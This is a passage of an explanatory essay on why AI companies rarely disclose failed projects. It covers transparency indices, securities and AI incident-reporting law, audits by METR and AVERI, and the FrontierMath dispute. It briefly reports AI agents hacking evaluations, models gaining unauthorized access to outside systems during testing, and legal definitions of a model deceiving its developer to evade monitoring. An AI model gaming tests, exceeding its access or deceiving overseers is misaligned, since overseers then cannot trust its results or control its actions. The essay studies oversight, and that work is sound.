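| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Average | 55 | 49 |

Their average fell by only about six points, and the comparison isn't exact because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. The better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped answering questions they had answered before. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither did so in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4.

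The index is a poor guide to failed projects because none of its indicators covers whether a company canceled a model, restarted a training run or gave up on a method. Meta's score is for Llama 4, so it would have been the same if Behemoth had never existed. Nine companies got the point for providing a roadmap of future models and products, but no indicator covers what happened to the previous roadmap. In principle, a company could abandon three models in a year and still score 100.

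The index comes closest with its questions about total cost and about computing use, including experiments. Only IBM and Writer answered them. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. It spent $2 million on the final pre-training run, $2 million on searching for good settings, $4 million on processing data, and $2 million on later training and its experiments. Counting only the final run would have left out 80% of the total.

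Companies that release weights aren't necessarily more forthcoming. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all release weights, had an average score of about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### The reasons companies give

OpenAI gave the best-known explanation for withholding technical details in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It left out the model's size, hardware, training computation, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more than safety in that decision at the time. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used OpenAI's position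 as an example of the field becoming less open.

Anthropic told Wan and colleagues that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that the company was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave a specific reason. For example, it argued that rivals could work out how Google had built a model by combining the amount of computing with the model's architecture and a summary of its data.

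These statements are about successful models, but competitors can also learn from failures. DeepSeek's account of its trouble with tree search might have saved another laboratory months of work.

**Lawsuits.** Wan and colleagues think that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case with authors for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues also suggest that a company that reports a model's risks may make it easier for injured customers to sue. A candid postmortem has the same drawback, since a plaintiff can learn from it what the company knew and when.

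Higher penalties for withholding information won't necessarily make companies disclose more. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who may have to pay damages for withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increases, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller. The model covers a single sale, so it is a reason for caution about one kind of penalty, not evidence that disclosure laws in general fail.

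**Raising money.** Wan and colleagues note that some companies use their roadmaps to attract investment for larger training runs. Such a company has good reason to publicize its plans but little reason to explain why its last run disappointed. According to *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading*, a theoretical article on companies going public, disclosure reassures investors who fear that others know more than they do, but strategic silence can support a higher share price. Anthropic, which filed to sell shares in October 2026, now faces that choice, within limits set by securities law.

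The people who could explain a failure may not be free to speak. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticizing the company, and that those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI soon said it would not enforce these terms. Others may have moved on. After Meta's reorganization, its new AI leaders had little to gain from investigating a model their predecessors had started. Yann LeCun discussed Llama 4's benchmark results with a newspaper only as he was leaving Meta.

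Academic habits also make reports of failure less common. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 social science experiments and found that those with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found no effect. They were also 60 points more likely to be written up at all, so much of the selection happened before journal editors saw a paper. AI companies seem to have similar habits. Twelve of the 13 in the index published tests of what their models could do, but only four evaluated the risks before release and published those results along with the model.

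### How much secrecy is reasonable

Some secrecy protects people other than the company. A postmortem on a security hole could help attackers if the company published it before fixing the hole, and a postmortem on a chatbot fault could expose private conversations. Google warned that details of its training data might help someone poison it by planting text on the web that would make a future model misbehave.

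Wan and colleagues accept that such tradeoffs exist but think companies overstate them. Their best example is the indicator on how companies protect their model weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies described their measures, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security when declining to answer other questions. These general descriptions gave outsiders something to assess without helping thieves much. General descriptions of many failed projects should do the same. An attacker would learn nothing useful from knowing how much Meta spent on Behemoth, or whether the main problem was in the data or the model's design.

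The commercial argument is harder to answer. A company that pays for an experiment can reasonably object to giving the result to rivals who paid nothing, and if it always had to, it might run fewer experiments. But the company may lose less by publishing than everyone else gains. If five laboratories would each spend $10 million on the same dead end, a report from the first could save the other four a total of $40 million. The first laboratory gets none of that saving, so it will publish less than would be best for society, even when its decision makes sense for its own business.

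IBM shows that a company can disclose far more than its rivals and stay in business. It got all 34 of the index's points for what went into its model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by the index's own team, treats such differences as largely a matter of choice. This seems too simple, because IBM had less to lose from disclosure. Its model was small and did not compete with OpenAI's or Google's for first place, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they want to know what is in it, and IBM advertises its openness to them.

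Another argument for secrecy is that engineers may write less honestly if they know customers and lawyers will read their reports. Google keeps most of its postmortems internal, but GitLab found a reasonable compromise by publishing the mistakes and leaving out the names. A company could also write one version for its staff and a shorter one for the public, but outsiders could not tell what it had cut.

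### Why companies sometimes speak

Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. In the simple models, a manager cares only about today's share price, and Grossman's seller doesn't expect to deal with the buyer again. But an AI company with monthly subscribers has to consider whether they will renew.

This helps explain why companies publish postmortems much more often for faults in live products than for training runs. When Anthropic wrote its April 2026 postmortem, users had already noticed that Claude Code was getting worse, and Laurenzo had published an analysis of the decline, so p was close to 1. If Anthropic had said nothing, customers would have assumed the worst, as some already did. OpenAI was in the same position in April 2025, after people had posted many examples of GPT-4o's flattery on social media.

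Richarson summarizes another of Verrecchia's results, that the more precise a company's information is, the harder it is to justify withholding it. The timing of these accounts fits that result. Anthropic could have offered only guesses before it traced the complaints to particular changes, but keeping quiet would have been more damaging once it had found three causes with dates.

Companies also want to give their own version before someone else does. After a leak, as after an announcement, outsiders know that there is a result to report. The company can then explain itself or, as Meta did with Behemoth, leave the story to unnamed sources. Cursor let an outsider be the first to report that its browser didn't compile.

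Openness can also help with hiring. Apple was known for keeping its AI research secret, and outsiders blamed this for its difficulty in attracting researchers. In December 2016 it announced that it would let them publish. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and engineers deciding where to work can learn a lot from how a company describes its mistakes. But a company can satisfy most researchers by letting them publish what worked, so hiring gives it much less reason to report failed projects.

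## What the law makes companies disclose

The law sometimes requires companies to disclose failures they would rather keep quiet about. Securities law protects people from losing money on shares they know too little about, and newer AI laws in California, New York and the European Union are meant to protect people from dangerous models. A company may not have to disclose a failed project under either kind of law if the project threatens neither investors nor public safety.

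### Zillow's houses

In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Public companies, whose shares anyone can buy, publish accounts every quarter. They must also report some events, including a material loss in an asset's value, generally within four business days.

Zillow, a property website, used software to predict house prices and bought homes to renovate and resell. In October 2021 it paused its purchases, blaming a shortage of labor and builders, and two weeks later it announced it was leaving the home-buying business (Fortune, 2021). It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021).

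Zillow (2021) disclosed a write-down (a cut in the recorded value of an asset) of about $304 million, because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the next quarter and to cut about 25% of its staff. The write-down was plainly material, since it was nearly as large as the company's $328 million net loss for the quarter.

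Few AI companies have published costs as precise as Zillow's for a failed project. Even so, Zillow reported three different figures for its home-buying business's losses in the same quarter: a $304 million write-down, an adjusted loss of $381 million and a pre-tax loss of $422 million. It defined all three, so readers can see what each one includes.

Zillow was less informative about causes. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which leaves unclear whether the software, its data or the managers using it were at fault. The earlier explanation was incomplete too. Zillow did lack renovation capacity, and in November it still blamed that shortage for disappointing revenue, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) described overpaying as the underlying problem.

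### Why a failed training run leaves no write-down

Under American accounting rules, companies usually count research as an expense when they spend the money. They have to record a loss when an asset such as a house falls in value, but a failed training run leaves no asset on the books to write down. Its cost is already included in total research and development expenses, which companies don't have to break down by project.

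Meta's Behemoth shows how small a share of that total a famous failure can be. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token. Meta's launch post gave 288 billion such parameters, so 30 trillion tokens would need

6 × (288 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

At the speed Meta reported, 390 trillion operations a second per chip, this comes to about 37 million GPU-hours, or $74 million at $2 an hour. This rough estimate covers only the main run. Even if experiments and salaries made the project ten times as expensive, it would have cost about 1% of the $71 billion Meta earned before tax in 2024. Accountants often use 5% as a first test of materiality, though the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warns against relying on a percentage alone.

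Meta reports its virtual-reality business as a separate segment, so investors can see that it lost $17.7 billion in 2024. They can find out much less about the Llama models, which have no segment of their own.

A better argument that Behemoth was material is that Meta's future profits might depend on having a leading model. But companies don't always have to disclose even material facts immediately. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over silence alone; the silence must have made a statement misleading. A company that has never described a project is therefore less exposed to such a suit than one that has praised it.

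In 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google did not disclose the bug, and its parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. After the press revealed the bug, shareholders sued. An appeals court let the case proceed, partly because a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possible risk when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

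### When a private company sells shares

A private company can raise billions from wealthy investors without publishing accounts. It may not defraud them, and large investors can demand information in their contracts, but the public has no right to see that information. Until October 2026, outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances mainly from leaks. In August, for example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report, based on documents seen by Bloomberg, that Anthropic had lost almost $42 billion in 2025.

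A company that plans to sell shares to the public can submit the first draft of its registration statement, the Form S-1, in private. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted one, and the public version followed on October 26. SEC procedures require a company to publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Readers can compare the drafts to see what the company added or cut.

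*Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, less than 1% of the total loss.

The filing also contained unflattering facts about the business. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies, which would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion for the first half of the year. It disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security testing.

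About 94 pages of Anthropic's S-1 cover risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline". Such warnings are useful, but they describe what might go wrong, and a company also has a legal reason to list every danger it can think of. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about risks to people other than investors, and wants a second prospectus for the public, which securities law doesn't require.

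The SEC also does not check that a prospectus is true. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The filing's figures on code written by Claude are therefore still developer claims. But investors who lose money can sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that the rules required, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. This gives Anthropic's lawyers a stronger reason to check a number in the filing than one in a blog post.

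Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company now has to report its results every quarter. When Williams (2026) reviewed the S-1 in October, in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, third-quarter revenue was known only from press reports. Quarterly reports will include such figures, but not the number of training runs Anthropic abandoned.

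### Presto's human order-takers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. On January 14, 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors about the product. *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025) cautiously described this as the first case against a public company for "AI washing", which means exaggerating what a company's AI does.

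The SEC's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) describes two deceptions. From November 2021 to September 2022, every unit Presto had in commercial use ran on another company's technology, which Presto called "our technology". Presto then began installing its own system and told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking. In the original version, software turned the customer's speech into text, and a worker, usually in the Philippines or India, entered every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began testing in June 2023, still needed a worker for about 70% of orders.

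Presto also advertised "non-intervention" rates above 95%. It counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so a worker in Manila could enter the whole order without affecting the rate. Several executives saw the problem, and one complained internally in January 2023 that Presto was quoting accuracy above 95% to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

The law that Presto broke covers half-truths as well as false statements, and the SEC needed to show only negligence. The SEC cited an analyst as evidence that the omission was material. The analyst had assumed the rates accounted for any human help and would have considered the truth important in rating the stock. The SEC also found that nobody at Presto was formally responsible for the accuracy of its filings, and GitLab found a similar lack of responsibility for its backups.

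Presto corrected its statements between October and December 2023, after it learned of the investigation. It had raised about $59 million in two share sales while the misleading statements were uncorrected. The SEC took account of Presto's poor finances and cooperation, and only ordered it to stop breaking the law. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. By the time of the order, Presto had ended its duty to file public reports, and its business was passing to a new private company, as Presto (2025) announced. The order gives outsiders a very good account of what went wrong, but it came too late to help most investors.

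Private companies can face similar charges. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors did the work by hand. In both cases, the authorities acted because of what a company had told investors. They would have had a much weaker case against a company that tried to automate the work, failed, and said nothing to investors about it.

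### What counts as an AI safety incident

The AI laws apply to private companies too, but they have a narrower subject. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
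- a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, outside a test designed to bring out such behavior.

Only the last of these can happen without harming anyone. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that caused harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

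New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York kept a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million. For comparison, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

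The EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives the deadlines for these reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act.

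| Law | What counts as an incident | Who must be told, and when | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The four kinds above | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | No, only an anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The law does not require publication of individual reports |
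| EU AI Act and its code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | The Commission's AI Office: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | Not normally |

California's reports are exempt from public-records requests, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). They are also short, covering the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. The EU code is closer to requiring a postmortem, since it calls for the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and a final report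 within 60 days of resolving the problem.

These laws would probably not have required an incident report for any of the cancelled models described earlier. OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests. Even if those tests had shown that the model was deceptive, California does not count deception that appears only in a test designed to elicit it. By the estimate above, Behemoth's main run was about half the minimum size that SB 53 covers. The unauthorized access that Anthropic disclosed to investors probably wouldn't count in California either, unless someone was hurt or the model had also deceived Anthropic.

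SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety framework and, with each new model, a transparency report that includes the results of their tests for catastrophic risk. If they remove anything, they must describe the kind of information and explain why they removed it, which is more than most voluntary accounts do. But the report is due only when a company makes a model available to others, so a company that cancels a launch doesn't have to publish one.

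Authorities may still learn of such a model privately. California requires companies to submit regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A company that plans to offer a model in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that Behemoth crossed. Companies don't have to explain in either document why a project failed or what it cost.

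### Cruise's incomplete report

The new AI laws have little history of enforcement, but a self-driving car case shows what can happen when a company leaves the worst part of an incident out of its report. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

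Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning but left it out of its written reports to the federal road safety agency. In meetings with regulators, its staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event but didn't mention the dragging. Connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and published its report in January 2024, along with an engineering analysis of the crash. The report blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Few companies have published anything so critical of their own managers. But Cruise chose and paid the investigators, who found that the evidence did not show intent to mislead. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report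 to influence an investigation.

Cruise paid a $112,500 penalty to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal safety agency and a $500,000 criminal fine, about $2.1 million in all. Losing its permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company laid off about a quarter of its staff, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. The crash was only part of the reason, since General Motors also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. Still, a regulator that can take away a permit has much more power over a company than one that can fine it $1 million.

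### What medicine did about missing trials

Medicine has made more progress against selective reporting than software has, because medical regulators often hold records that companies can't edit. In a 2008 study of 12 antidepressants, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had records of all 74 trials that the companies registered with it.

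The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Companies and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, they published 3 as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. A doctor reading the journals would therefore have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently positive:

48/51 ≈ 94%.

The published results also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did. The drugs worked on average, so the harm came from doctors overestimating their effect.

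From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been publicly registered before they enrolled patients. A 2007 US law required many trials to register and to post their results, generally within a year of finishing. Registration shows that a trial exists, so people can notice if its results go unreported. It also commits researchers to a main outcome in advance, which makes it harder to measure ten outcomes and report only the best.

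Some evidence suggests that this worked. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, when researchers began registering the trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Changes in treatments and trial methods may also have contributed. In 2022, Turner's team repeated its comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that companies had published 7 of 15 negative trials as negative, up from 3 of 36 in the earlier comparison.

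Many trials are not reported as the law requires. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due under the US law. Only 41% had been reported on time, and 64% had been reported at all. The government could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. The researchers could calculate these figures only because the registry listed the trials with missing results, and nobody can do the same for unreported AI projects.

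Engineering projects are harder to register than clinical trials. A trial has a clear beginning, a fixed treatment and a main outcome that researchers can state in advance. Marin, by contrast, sensibly changed its optimizer settings and its model's design during training. A laboratory may also run thousands of small experiments for each model it releases, and registering them all would create a lot of paperwork that few people would read. There is also an ethical reason to register trials that doesn't apply to most software, because patients take risks so that others can learn from the results. Finally, a drug company has to show the FDA its failures as well as its successes to get approval to sell a drug, while no AI regulator receives a comparable file.

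The largest training runs resemble trials more than most engineering does. They are few, expensive and planned months ahead, and the developer could record a target and a budget before starting. The EU's notification rule already identifies some of them by size.

### A failure that nobody has to report

Suppose a company spends $500 million on a model that turns out no better than its last one, and deletes it without telling anyone. If the company is private, it does not have to publish its accounts. If it is as large and profitable as Meta, it can include the money in its total research spending, and the amount is probably too small to be material. Nobody was hurt, so there is no incident to report. The company also does not have to publish a transparency report, because it released nothing.

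SB 53 would give little help to an employee who thought the public should know that their company had wasted $500 million. The law protects staff who tell the authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and wasting money doesn't fall into either category.

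## How independent evaluation works and where it falls short

When a company doesn't explain what happened in a project and isn't legally required to, outsiders can sometimes find out by testing what the company made. Programmers did this with Cursor's browser and Anthropic's C compiler within days, without asking permission. Testing an unreleased model or a company's internal practices takes longer because the evaluator has to negotiate with the company first. The terms they agree on affect what the evaluator can find and publish.

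### From question to publication

The evaluator starts by choosing a question. If the company helps choose it, the company can steer the evaluator toward its best-behaved product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls the resulting mistake "portfolio blindness", where an auditor may correctly find that a company's main model is well controlled while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.

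Who pays the evaluator also matters. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. They would prefer other sources of payment, such as insurers, a fund run by regulators or an industry-wide levy, but they don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on which works best. METR, the nonprofit behind several of the assessments described earlier, accepts no payment for its evaluations. However, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it uses access and tokens that companies provide, so it still depends on their goodwill.

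Next the evaluator needs access, which before a launch rarely lasts more than a few weeks and sometimes lasts only days. Brundage and colleagues list what can go wrong in that time: very low limits on requests, software bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and companies that update the model partway through or switch to a weaker version when their servers are busy. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions. Such training could make the same test unreliable for the next model.

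When the evaluator runs the test, a model will score too low if it gets poor instructions or too little computing power, and an agent can score too high by cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that looked successful but in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in some other way. An evaluator can also mislead itself by trying several measures and keeping the most striking result. It can avoid this by registering its questions and measures beforehand, as medical researchers do.

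The company then usually sees a draft. It can catch mistakes, but it can also press for softer wording. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and told them it was not asking for their approval. METR made minor edits in response. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording a company's objections in the final document so readers can see what it disputed.

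The last step is publication, which a company may be able to veto. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. The four companies had no such right over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but each could redact its own confidential information. Until a company had approved the use of that information, it could also leave the project without any announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

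METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. It pushed back only on redactions it thought important, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but an evaluator that leaves them out only when they are unflattering will make companies look slightly better than they are.

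### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator's access limits which of the six questions about a project it can answer.

| Access | What the evaluator can establish | What it usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How well the product works now, compared with any target the company announced | What else the company tried, what the project cost, why it went wrong |
| Released artifact, such as code, weights or logs | The outcome, in a test that others can repeat. A full history also shows many of the attempts and some causes. | Private aims, the full cost, and attempts missing from the release |
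| Private model | The outcome before launch, and how the model behaves without its usual safeguards | Discarded attempts, cost and most causes |
| Internal records and staff | The aim, the attempts, the cost, the outcome and the causes | Anything the company hides or did not record |

Evaluators with deeper access can check more, but it becomes harder for readers to check the evaluators' work. Anyone can download Bun's code and look for mistakes in Sumner's account. Almost nobody can do the same for METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, because Anthropic redacted parts of it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

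METR published a table of the important evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than leaving the gaps unmarked. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment as well as its honesty, and a second evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from the same records.

### AVERI's assurance levels

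Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies. In a paper with co-authors from many other organizations, he proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
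| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model through an API, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangerous capabilities, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial view of a model's workings, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs |
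| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

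Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon.

Auditors can first detect selective reporting at AAL-2, where they can see results that the company didn't publish. Finding a project that the company never mentioned requires AAL-3 and depends on compute accounting, which means tracking how the company used all of its computing. For example, a cluster of 100,000 chips provides 216 million GPU-hours in 90 days. If the projects on the company's list add up to 180 million, the auditors can ask about the other 36 million, which is almost exactly the size of Behemoth's main training run by the estimate given earlier.

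However, these audits are about safety and security. If the company explained that the missing 36 million GPU-hours were used on a model that performed badly, and the auditors confirmed that the model was harmless and securely stored, their job would be done. They would have no reason to tell the public how much money the company had wasted.

### Audits since the proposal

In their paper, Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its own models among the first AAL-1 audits. At the time, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary customers.

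METR has done much of the published work since. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it knew what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. An evaluator that needs a company's cooperation can evidently still publish an unfavorable conclusion, and Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards.

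In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. METR's November assessment looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in length and access, although it covered one subject rather than the whole company.

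Anthropic also listed criteria for evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it. METR is more independent financially than practically, since its team can't work without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic named two other evaluators: SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture had announced a multiyear business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, so it could lose business by publishing a harsh report.

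All of this remains voluntary. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. In August, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that the public knew about recent hacking failures by AI systems only because the companies had disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise. (Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that campaigns for independent verification of AI.)

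### FrontierMath and OpenAI's o3

The best-known dispute over an AI benchmark's independence began in November 2024, when Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished math problems. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models solved less than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 and announced that it had scored just over 25%.

The public learned that OpenAI had paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark only on the day OpenAI unveiled o3. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* then drew attention to mathematicians who had written problems without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Epoch apologized and gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

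OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the questions and the solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the score, but could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

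OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the FrontierMath problems. A company can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by collecting more training data in the subjects the test covers. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

The 50 reserved problems were meant to allow independent checks, so that nobody had to rely on trust. In its first reply, Epoch described the set as "unseen-by-OpenAI", but it later said that the set was unfinished and that OpenAI would see the questions but not the solutions. Nobody had therefore used it to check o3's score as of January 2025. The Decoder quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, as saying he believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model itself.

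Fifty problems is also a small sample. If a model's true success rate is 25% on every problem, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between its scores on the 50 reserved problems and the other 250. The reserved set could therefore reveal a large unfair advantage but probably not a small one.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. Epoch tested it and got about 10%, less than half the score announced in December. Epoch offered several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used a better harness or let the model compute for longer on each problem. The tests also used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in the older one and 290 in the newer.

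The difference in problems probably can't explain the gap alone. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the newer version contained all of the old problems, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%.

However, the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said that the released o3 was a different model and used less computing power. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released version for speed and practical use. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, obtained with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's result.

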